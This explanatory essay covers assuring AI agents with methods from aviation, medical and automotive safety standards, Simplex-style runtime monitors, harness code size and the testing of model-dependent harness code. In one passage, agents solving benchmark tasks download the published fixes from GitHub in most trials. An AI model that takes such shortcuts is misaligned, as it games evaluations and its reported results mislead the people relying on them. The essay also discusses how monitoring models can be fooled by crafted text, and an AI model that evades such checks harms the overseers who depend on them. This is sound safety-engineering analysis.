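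## The case for containment: how safety standards treat parts that cannot be verified

Patients recovering from major surgery often control their own morphine by pressing a button on an infusion pump. An overdose can kill, and no engineer can verify that a patient, who may be confused or in severe pain, will press the button safely. The pump therefore limits the dose, however often the patient presses. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, uses this example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) to show that a system can be safe even if one part of it cannot be verified.

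The containment view treats a language model like this patient, as a part to limit rather than verify. Engineers of aircraft, medical devices and cars have worked this way for decades, and their standards set out what containment requires.

### What airborne software has to show

Aviation authorities use a guidance document called DO-178C to decide whether to approve aircraft software. The developer first establishes how bad a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor failures. Level E software has no effect on safety. The number of objectives the developer must meet rises from 26 at Level D to 71 at Level A.

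Many of these objectives concern traceability. Developers link each high-level requirement to low-level requirements, and link those to specific lines of source code. Tests cover the requirements. The links run in both directions, so an inspector can point to any line and ask which requirement it serves. If it serves none, the developer has to remove the line or explain it.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the program those tests exercise. In the refund agent, one line accepts a refund if the amount is at most 100 dollars and the payee matches the order. Level C requires tests to execute every statement, and a single refund is enough to execute this line. Level B also requires each decision to be both true and false during testing, so the tester needs one accepted refund and one rejected. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.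 That takes three refunds, such as 80 dollars to the right payee, 80 to the wrong payee and 120 to the right payee.

A learned component breaks this chain between the requirements and the code. No line of code in a neural network implements "recognise a runway sign", because training spreads that ability across the weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning model can't meet the traceability objectives. Structural coverage is easy to achieve, but an inspector learns little from it, because the code that runs a network is mostly arithmetic and one image may execute nearly all of it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation study, CoDANN II, which found that for such systems "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

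At Level D the gap doesn't matter, because the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply there. Higher levels need some substitute for the missing evidence. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a neural network developed for Level C. Its developers analysed 23 objectives that machine learning might affect. They met 14 directly and covered 4 by testing the network model instead of the executable code. They justified the other 5 by architectural mitigation, which means other parts of the system compensate for what nobody can show about the network.

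### Why testing does not fill the gap

Testing alone cannot replace documentation for the most critical aircraft functions, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

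Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA worked out how long a test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Suppose a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, and failures arrive at a constant rate. The average time to a failure is then:

```
10 hours / -ln(1 - 10^-9)  ≈  10^10 hours
```

Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still be poor evidence of the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about tests that find no failures. A tester who starts with no opinion and sees no failure in 1,000 hours can give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures, and much greater confidence would have to come from beliefs held before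 the test.

Redundancy does not clearly solve the problem, because it relies on versions of a program written by separate teams failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify that assumption. If three versions vote on each answer and each fails once in a million runs, independence would mean that two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places.

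Some agent harnesses use a second model to check the first, as Claude Code's auto mode does. If the acting model makes a dangerous request once in a thousand turns, and the checking model misses one dangerous request in a thousand, more than one turn in a million may still go wrong. The same requests may confuse both models, and an attacker can write text designed to fool both.

The case against relying on tests is weaker when the stakes are lower. A shop that loses 80 dollars on each wrong refund might accept one mistake in a thousand, and several thousand test conversations could check for that rate if the invented customers resembled the real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They added that cheaper computing had made much longer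 tests feasible, which made it more important to ask whether the test oracle was right.

### Keeping unverified parts apart

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance. It covers off-the-shelf software not written for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may use such software but must identify the exact version, state what the device needs from it and consider what would happen if it failed. If the device could injure someone, the manufacturer must also review any list of known faults that the supplier publishes. When judging how much assurance the software needs, the manufacturer assumes it will fail but can take account of protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the dose.

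A commercial language model resembles this category because its customers have no detailed record of how the developer made it, but it fits poorly in other respects. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the customer can't identify the version. A list of known faults is also less useful for a model than for a database, because a model's mistakes depend heavily on the wording of each request.

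IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. For a function in continuous use, level 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If one program performs functions at different levels, its developer must build the whole program to the highest level or show that the parts are sufficiently independent. A chemical plant can therefore use an ordinary control system next to a separate shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The operator can't claim that the ordinary system has fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, without building it to the standard. The shutdown system has to provide whatever further safety the plant needs.

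ISO 26262, the car safety standard, lets a manufacturer split a safety requirement between independent components. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and ordinary quality management ranks below A. A level D requirement can be split so that one component must meet level D in full while the other needs only ordinary quality management. For example, an elaborate program could decide how much torque an electric motor delivers, while a small level D program cuts the power if the torque exceeds what the driver's pedal allows. The manufacturer must show that a fault in the elaborate program can't corrupt the small one or stop it from running.

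The refund agent meets a version of this condition because its model has no tool that can change `allowed`, but a coding agent that can edit its own permission file does not meet it.

These standards rest more on engineering judgement than on measured results. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a finished system. An agent developer who copies their structure gets a sensible way to separate duties but can't derive a failure rate from it.

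### A simple controller behind a complex one

Separation leaves open what the trusted part should do when the untrusted part goes wrong. Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" answers this with the Simplex architecture. His later paper introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is then always correct, whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

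Checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. The commands that an aircraft or car controller issues are often impossible to check for correctness in this way. Sha's solution is to check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the system accepts the command without proof that it is correct.

A Simplex system has an untrusted complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two kinds of state that this design depends on. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but in some admissible states the simple controller can no longer prevent a later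 violation.

A car driving towards a wall shows the difference. It travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can save it. Suppose the decision module runs every half second, and the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in between. In the worst case, the car covers another 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The module must therefore start braking unless the wall is at least 54.35 metres away. Written as a program, the rule is:

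```
every half second:
    command = complex_controller(state)
    if every state that command could lead to in the
       next half second is recoverable:
        apply(command)
    else:
        apply(simple_controller(state))
```

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this check as a test of what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. The proof is another induction. If the car starts in a recoverable state, both an approved command and the safety controller leave it in one. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a random number generator.

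The guarantee assumes that the braking figures are right and that the decision module and the simple controller run correctly in every interval. If all three components run on one computer and the complex controller crashes it, the guarantee no longer holds. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify that the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one and that the simple one always runs on time.

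Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later proved that checks during operation can replace the required advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

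ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, applies the same idea to drones that contain functions nobody has assured by the usual methods. It describes run-time assurance, in which a safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the unassured function, with a threshold set inside the true safety limits. When the behaviour crosses the threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. An input manager checks unassured data for consistency before the monitor uses it. The developer must assure the monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager.

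One of the standard's examples is a ground-collision avoidance system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the recovery function in the automatic version as a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The standard also lets developers upgrade the unassured function after certification with little new approval work. Agent developers, who change models often, would welcome something similar.

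Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who belonged to the group that revised the standard, explain its coverage rule in *ASTM F3269*. For every condition in which the unassured function is meant to operate, the developer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The protective parts also need the level of assurance that the unassured function would have needed on its own, so a monitor for a Level A function must meet Level A.

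### What the new standards allow

Other committees are trying to assure the learned component itself. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It allows a learned component to perform part of a safety-related function if the manufacturer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and supports that argument with evidence about data, training and monitoring in use.

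The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention, according to the agency's account of its approach to AI for a September 2026 conference. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA will extend them to generative AI later. A draft concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is guidance for discussion and doesn't yet permit anyone to fly such a system.

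SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, are preparing joint guidelines, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. In August 2025, their committee's slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* presents the development process at the core of the guidelines. The guidelines would let applicants justify a learned component through the process that produced it, instead of through the link from each requirement to code that DO-178C calls for.

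The international bodies ISO and IEC recognise containment as one option. Their technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing more detailed specifications, TS 22440, and closed comments on a draft of the third part in April 2026.

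None of these documents is written for an agent that reads email and runs shell commands, but one remark in EASA's conference paper also applies to agents. The agency would not necessarily require organisations to qualify an AI tool if they verify all of its output fully and independently. This applies the idea in Sha's sorting example to regulatory policy, and it would suit an agent that writes proofs for a proof checker much better than one that writes to customers.

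### Agents without a safe fallback

In a doctoral thesis under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) argued that Simplex applies well beyond control systems as a way of combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. A harness seems to fit this design, with the model as the complex controller and the permission layer as the decision module. But Simplex also needs a measurable set of recoverable states and a simple controller that keeps the system within them, and a general agent often lacks both.

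A car's speed and its distance from a wall can be measured, and physics limits how fast they change. An agent that answers a manager's email has no comparable measurements, because whether a reply does harm may depend on what it promises, who forwards it and what the company agreed last week. A car heading for a wall can be stopped while there is still room to brake, but an email can do harm in a single step, and the agent can't recall it after sending it. A monitor therefore has to judge the text before it is sent, probably with another model that nobody can verify.

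Stopping the agent can also do damage. Suppose a coding agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If the harness stops the agent after 6,000, neither database is complete, and the shop's website may be unable to find thousands of customers. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its recovery function is a manoeuvre. A recovery function for the database move would have to finish the job or undo it, and somebody would have to write it beforehand. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use, even for narrow physical systems. Users of a general agent give it tasks that its developers never considered.

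Computing has some general-purpose fallbacks. A database transaction either takes effect completely or leaves no change, version control can restore earlier files, and developers can discard a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, along with whatever the agent did inside it. With a transaction, the interrupted move would have been harmless. But these methods reverse only changes to data the developer controls, so they can't recall an email or a bank transfer. ASTM's rule would forbid a general agent from taking such actions wherever no recovery function exists, which would remove much of its usefulness. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, though that person would have to notice the problem and act in time.

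Defenders of containment can reply that many businesses don't need a general agent. The refund agent has a measurable state, at least for money, and a tolerable fallback:

```
state:     total refunds paid or reserved today
safe:      total <= 2000
monitor:   allow a refund only if amount > 0
           and total + amount <= 2000
fallback:  pay nothing and pass the customer to a person
```

The condition `amount > 0` blocks negative refunds, which would lower the total and make room for more payments. Timing also matters, as it did for the car. If the total is 1,900 dollars and two conversations each request 80 dollars at the same moment, both may pass against the old total, bringing the amount paid to 2,060 dollars. The monitor prevents this by checking the total and reserving the money in one indivisible step before it approves a payment. Unlike a car, the total doesn't keep moving after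 the monitor refuses a request, so the shop needs no safety margin below 2,000 dollars.

A refusal delays an honest customer, but most shops would accept that if staff could take over. The shop must also be able to survive losing the whole 2,000 dollars to false claims about intact teapots, much as the pump's designers chose a dose that a patient can survive.

Containing the agent's unrestricted email tool is harder, because a daily total can't measure the harm of a leaked order. The shop could apply ASTM's rule and remove the tool, leaving only fixed messages to the address on the customer's account. The agent would still write its own replies in the chat, where it might promise a refund that the monitor would block.

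## How much of an agent is ordinary code

The core of mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* reports that the version it examined of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through messaging apps, had 851,000 lines in the whole repository, including over 196,000 in the harness.

Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source private but accidentally released it at the end of March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had apparently uploaded the original code to NPM, a public platform for sharing software, instead of only the finished program. The upload contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Barbaste and colleagues used a circulating copy of this source in their study of eleven harnesses. By July, Claude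 Code's users were running a newer version.

Even harnesses that their developers promote as minimal can be part of large projects. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) reports that the loop of the coding agent Pi takes up 796 of the 146,170 lines in its repository.

| Agent | Lines of code | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | about 100 | core only | Barbaste and colleagues |
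| Aider | 20,200 | project code | *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* |
| Pi | 146,170 | repository | Dai |
| OpenHands | 194,800 | project code | *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* |
| Claude Code | around 500,000 | accidentally released source | Nolan |
| OpenClaw | 851,000 | repository | *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* |
| Codex | about 1.1 million | main source tree | Barbaste and colleagues |

These counts follow different rules, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The small counts also leave out dependencies, which an auditor still has to trust. For example, mini-SWE-agent calls models through the LiteLLM library, and LangChain's harness DeepAgents gets its loop from another LangChain product.

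### What the extra code does

Barbaste and colleagues report that most of the code in the large harnesses has little to do with completing tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code consists of terminal, web and desktop clients and a software development kit. Codex has hundreds of thousands of lines for plugins, a voice feature and connections to other programs.

Some of the remaining code deals with safety. mini-SWE-agent limits only the cost and number of steps of a run, though it can run inside a container. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. Other code helps an agent recover from failures. OpenHands saves every event to a permanent log, so users can replay a session or branch from an earlier point. It also detects five patterns that indicate the agent may be stuck. To save money, Claude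 Code sends some tool definitions only when the model needs them.

None of the eleven harnesses runs on a general-purpose agent framework, so an auditor can't review one shared library and apply the findings to all of them. The code that most needs attention is the minority that depends on the model's output, which averaged 22% of lines in the ten agents that *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* measured.

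### Evidence that harnesses can shrink

If most of a harness's code serves purposes other than completing tasks, a much smaller harness should complete about as many. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is the best test of this. Earlier comparisons mostly used one run per model in each harness, although results from repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by up to 6 percentage points. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs without changes to measure how much results varied by chance.

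On several hundred bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Some differences were larger. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the output limit, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

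Adding code to a harness doesn't reliably help either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code on 50 tasks, using the same earlier-generation model throughout. The share of tasks solved fluctuated around 30.5% with no significant trend, while average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. Newer models might make better use of the added features.

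Some developers have already removed parts of their agent harnesses. Dai found that DeepAgents had dropped its standard prompt and no longer included a planning component by default. The JAZ framework goes further by having the model write its own workflow. Li and colleagues had JAZ improve its own prompt and tools as it worked on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps. It scored 74%, while a harness built for self-improvement scored 70% to 75% at higher cost.

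A developer can also train a model to behave as if a harness were still there. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built specialised harnesses for spreadsheets, app use and chemistry. A second agent, guided by these harnesses, reviewed each response from a small model and corrected it where necessary before it took effect. *Harness-Zero* then trained the small model on the corrected runs and removed the specialised harnesses and the reviewer, leaving only mini-SWE-agent. Average success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with the specialised harnesses.

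### Evidence that the harness still matters

Harness code makes a large difference when a model is weak or has little context to work with. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens. When the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work, the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness of about 12,000 lines for models small enough to run on a laptop. The harness does not mark a task as finished until it has checked the files. One such model scored 0.821 in this harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. Adding an instruction to check the files to the prompt did not close the gap between harnesses.

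In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, which had to answer questions about what people in short scenarios know and want. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91, though a stronger model gained less. Much of GPT-5.4-mini's gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, where people can also read how the decisions are made. But on one of the four benchmarks, the questions were regular enough for fixed rules to answer them, so the result may not hold for less regular tasks.

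The harness still affects how well strong models perform, though. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 36 to 31 in OpenHands but lost by 19 to 38 in Pi. Repeated runs vary enough that the first gap could easily be chance, but the second is hard to attribute to chance.

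Pi's shell has no default time limit, so 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. A reviewer could find the missing limit by reading the source, but would need to know the model to predict how much it matters, because GPT sets its own time limits on most shell commands.

Harnesses with similar scores can also solve different issues. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two harnesses using a Qwen model solved 100 and 101 of the same 411 issues, but the two sets of solved issues differed. Some of this difference is probably chance, since Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solved changed from one run to the next.

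Production code keeps growing. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) reports that the agent framework ZeroClaw reached 129,040 lines after growing 3.4-fold in seven days. Pi's developers had rejected a feature that compresses old context, but Dai found two versions of it in their code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) examined 57 harnesses written by AI models and found a correlation of 0.614 between lines of code and pass rate. Nearly all the variation in size was between models, so the correlation may only mean that better models write more code.

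### A limit on moving the harness into the model

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, give a mathematical reason why training can't always replace a harness. Their example is a network of N points joined by one-way links, and the task is to decide whether a route leads from point s to point t. The harness asks the model only whether one point links directly to another, and keeps track of the points it has reached:

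```
reached  = {s}
frontier = [s]
while frontier is not empty:
    u = frontier.remove_first()
    for every point v not in reached:
        if model("Is there a link from u to v?"):
            add v to reached and to frontier
return t in reached
```

This takes at most N² questions and memory proportional to N. The theorem compares it with a student model that receives the whole network at once and must answer without a harness. The student has a fixed number of layers, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input, and limited numerical precision. For an input of length n, it may write at most c × log₂(n + 1) reasoning tokens, where c is any constant fixed in advance.

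The theorem also assumes the widely believed conjecture that NL is not contained in TC⁰. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer, one allowed to guess, can solve using memory that grows only logarithmically with input size. TC⁰ is the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can compute the majority value of their inputs. Under these assumptions, no such student answers correctly for every network.

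The proof relies on the student writing at most c log₂ n symbols of reasoning. With an alphabet of A symbols, there are roughly A^(c log₂ n) possible reasoning texts, which equals n^(c log₂ A), a polynomial in n. A fixed-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel, so the student can solve only problems in TC⁰. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in NL, so if the student could solve it, all of NL would be in TC⁰, which contradicts the conjecture.

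The theorem doesn't cover students that write long chains of reasoning, as many current models do, or models that gain layers as the problem grows. Gai and colleagues also found that larger students can catch up in practice. On competition mathematics, a harness that called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times reached 43.6%. A student of the same size, trained on the harness's transcripts, levelled off near 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

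This is a reason to keep a loop with some memory, but the loop can be short. The one above has eight lines, and a model with a shell could write and run it. The student in *Harness-Zero* kept both a loop and a shell, which may be why it could match its specialised harness when the students of Gai and colleagues could not.

### What an audit gains and loses

Suppose the shop refunds an order only within 30 days of delivery. It can put this rule in the refund agent's permission layer:

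```
function allowed(call):
    if call.name != "issue_refund":
        return true
    order = database.get(call.order_id)
    return call.amount <= 100
       and call.payee == order.payment_method
       and days_since(order.delivered) <= 30
```

Or it can delete the last condition and add a sentence to the prompt: "Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days."

The second version leaves less code to verify. The auditor no longer has to check how `days_since` handles time zones, or whether the code wrongly accepts an order with no delivery date. Removing one condition makes little difference, but removing many across a harness leaves much less to verify. Black and colleagues suggested manual review for pieces of code under 100 lines, and Claude Code would divide into about 5,000 pieces of that size. A smaller harness also tends to have a smaller trusted computing base, meaning the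 parts that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold. The agent may also serve customers better, since the model could make an exception for someone whose parcel spent three weeks with a neighbour.

In exchange, the auditor loses the guarantee that the agent can refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days. A tester can confirm that a coded rule accepts day 30 and rejects day 31, and a proof can cover everything the model might write. If the rule is only a sentence in the prompt, the harness will refund an order of any age. For a database of 50,000 orders, of which the shop delivered 1,000 in the last 30 days, the agent can then refund all 50,000 instead of 1,000.

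The auditor then has to measure how often the model obeys. Suppose 300 independent test conversations about late orders produce no wrongful refunds. If the true rate of wrongful refunds were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for the kind of customers and the model version tested.

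The kind of training Ye and colleagues describe could remove the sentence as well. In one of their examples, a coded rule that blocks risky actions becomes a private warning to the reviewing agent during training, and afterwards remains only as a tendency in the model. Across 28 behaviours that the harnesses had produced and the original model lacked, the trained model recovered 82.3% on average. That is a good result for work habits, but it is not reliable enough to replace a limit on payments. If the shop trained its refund rule into a model this way, an auditor could read every file in the repository without learning that the 30-day limit existed.

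The auditor would then depend more on traces. Dai found that none of the three harnesses he studied keeps a tamper-evident record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness.

### Thin loops and thick permission layers

The 30-day rule shows why a harness's total size is a poor guide to how much an auditor can establish. The shop could delete a planner, a memory system and most of the prompt without changing which refunds are possible. It could also add daily limits and identity checks to `allowed` without lengthening the dozen-line loop. A better model may make control logic like the planner unnecessary, but the shop would still need the permission layer.

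The three real harnesses that Dai studied all have or borrow a small loop, but they handle isolation differently. DeepSeek's harness stops with an error if its sandbox is unavailable, while Pi has no sandbox and leaves users to set up their own container. JAZ adds separate checks for budgets and return values to its minimal loop. Over three months of 2026, Barbaste and colleagues saw rules of behaviour move from prompts into configuration, the opposite of what the shop did with its 30-day rule.

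There is also some evidence that permission code can be changed without making an agent worse at its job. In Qwen Code, Ben Sghaier and colleagues most often linked drops in quality to changes in context management and the code that communicates with the model. Changes to security components had safe or neutral outcomes, though this is a correlation within a single project.

A thin permission layer caused trouble in Liu and Han's own experiment. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and, at the network level, blocked everything except the connection to the model. That restriction was outside all three harnesses, so an auditor who read only the harness code would have missed it.

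## Testing code whose decisions come from a language model

A programmer who tests ordinary code supplies an input and expects the same output every time. The refund agent breaks this expectation at one line, `reply = model(context)`, because the model may answer the same complaint differently in two runs. A tester can replace the model with prepared replies to show what the agent is able to do, replay the model's replies from an earlier run to show what the agent did, or run the real model many times to show what the agent tends to do.

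### Replacing the model with a script

The cheapest approach is to swap the model for a fake one that returns replies from a list:

```
function test_refund_over_cap():
    model = script([
        refund_call(order=7, amount=100.01, payee=original_card),
        "I can't refund that amount."
    ])
    run("My teapot arrived broken.")
    assert payment_service.payments == []
```

The fake model requests a refund of 100.01 dollars on the first turn and apologises on the second. The test uses the real loop, parser and `allowed`, with a stand-in for the payment service that records any payment. It takes milliseconds, needs no real model and gives the same result every time. It shows how the code reacts to this refund request, which is part of what the agent can do, but not how often a real model would make the request.

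Scripts are most useful for replies that a real model seldom gives, such as an invented order number or a negative amount, but the tester has to think of each one. Property-based testing reduces that work. The tester states a property that should always hold, such as "every payment is above zero and at most 100 dollars", and a program tries to violate it by generating thousands of random tool calls, which would soon include a negative refund. Most such tools then simplify the failing case, so the programmer might see one refund of minus one cent instead of a sequence of forty calls.

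Testing with random inputs is weaker than a proof because it can miss a fault that affects one order number in a million. It also catches only faults that violate the property being checked. Catching two refunds of 90 dollars, for example, requires a check on the total paid per order.

### How thoroughly developers test this code

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* measured the existing tests of ten open-source agents. It identified model-dependent code by tracing model outputs through assignments, function calls and conditions. This code made up 22% of lines but contained 32% of branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. The developers' tests executed 44% of the model-dependent lines and caught 34% of the errors introduced in mutation testing.

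| Agent | Model-dependent share of lines | Share of those lines tested | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 15% | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 18% | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 23% | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | 43% | 54% | 35% |
| Browser Use | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | 9% | 45% | 24% |
| PR-Agent | 38% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 32% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 19% | 5% | 4% |

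Kimi Code's developers wrote fake models that follow a scripted conversation, local servers that imitate a model provider, and reusable helpers that build valid model replies. OpenClaw's tests also contain many fakes, but they are less organised, so a developer often has to rebuild the whole setup for each new case.

Coverage also varies with what the code does. In a sample of 700 conditions, tests exercised every outcome for half of the policy guards, which decide whether to permit an action, but for only 14% of the conditions that coordinate an agent's steps. A tester can easily fake a policy decision, whereas coordination depends on what happened earlier in the run. The result for policy guards is mildly encouraging for anyone auditing a permission layer, though the sample contained only 30 of them.

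The same paper presents HarnessTester, which finds model-dependent code that no test reaches and prompts a language model to write a test that would reach it. The parts of a harness depend on contracts between them, for example that every tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it. A test that breaks such a contract may fail for reasons that could never arise in use. HarnessTester's prompt therefore lists the kinds of contract to respect, and the model can look up the definition of any class or function it needs to build a realistic input. Running HarnessTester for two hours per project with GPT-5-mini raised coverage of model-dependent lines by 26 percentage points on average.

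HarnessTester then tested 100 functions in each of the latest codebases and found 122 bugs for about $82 in total. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. One was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before it saves an agent's history. The removal code skipped lists inside other lists, so a secret in a table row stayed in the saved file.

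In another experiment, the tool received the faulty functions behind 250 past bugs, but no description of what was wrong. It exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose test generators. That is a large improvement, but the tool missed 83% of the bugs even when given the functions that contained them.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of tests 157 open-source agent projects had. Of these projects, 87% had conventional tests and 61% had tests aimed at security or safety. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks. Only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection and similar manipulation. The figures don't measure how good the tests are. Browser Use, for instance, already had tests to check that it filters sensitive values out of action results, but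 HarnessTester still found the leak in Browser Use's saved history.

### Recording and replaying a run

Model replies that a programmer invents for a test may not resemble the ones that cause problems in use. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to build tests from real incidents. A developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. The software saves the input and output each time a run reaches one of these points. A full replay returns the saved output at each point, which reproduces what the agent did in that run without calling the model again.

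A "cut-point" replay returns saved outputs at some points and runs new code at the others. In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, a refund amount came from the order number. Suppose this had happened at the shop before it introduced the cap. A customer complains about order 4471, the model writes 4471 in the amount field, and the agent pays 4,471 dollars. A developer adds the cap and replays the incident. The replay returns the saved model reply, with 4471 in the amount field, but runs the new refund code, and the test checks that no money is paid out. The developer can see what the repaired agent can do with that reply without waiting for a live model to repeat the mistake.

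The errors a replay test can catch depend on which parts of the system it actually runs. If the test also replays the refund tool's saved result, it will always return a payment of 4,471 dollars, whatever the new code does. Chawla and Koul introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools for six incidents. Tests that replayed everything caught none of them, and tests that ran the tools caught 51.

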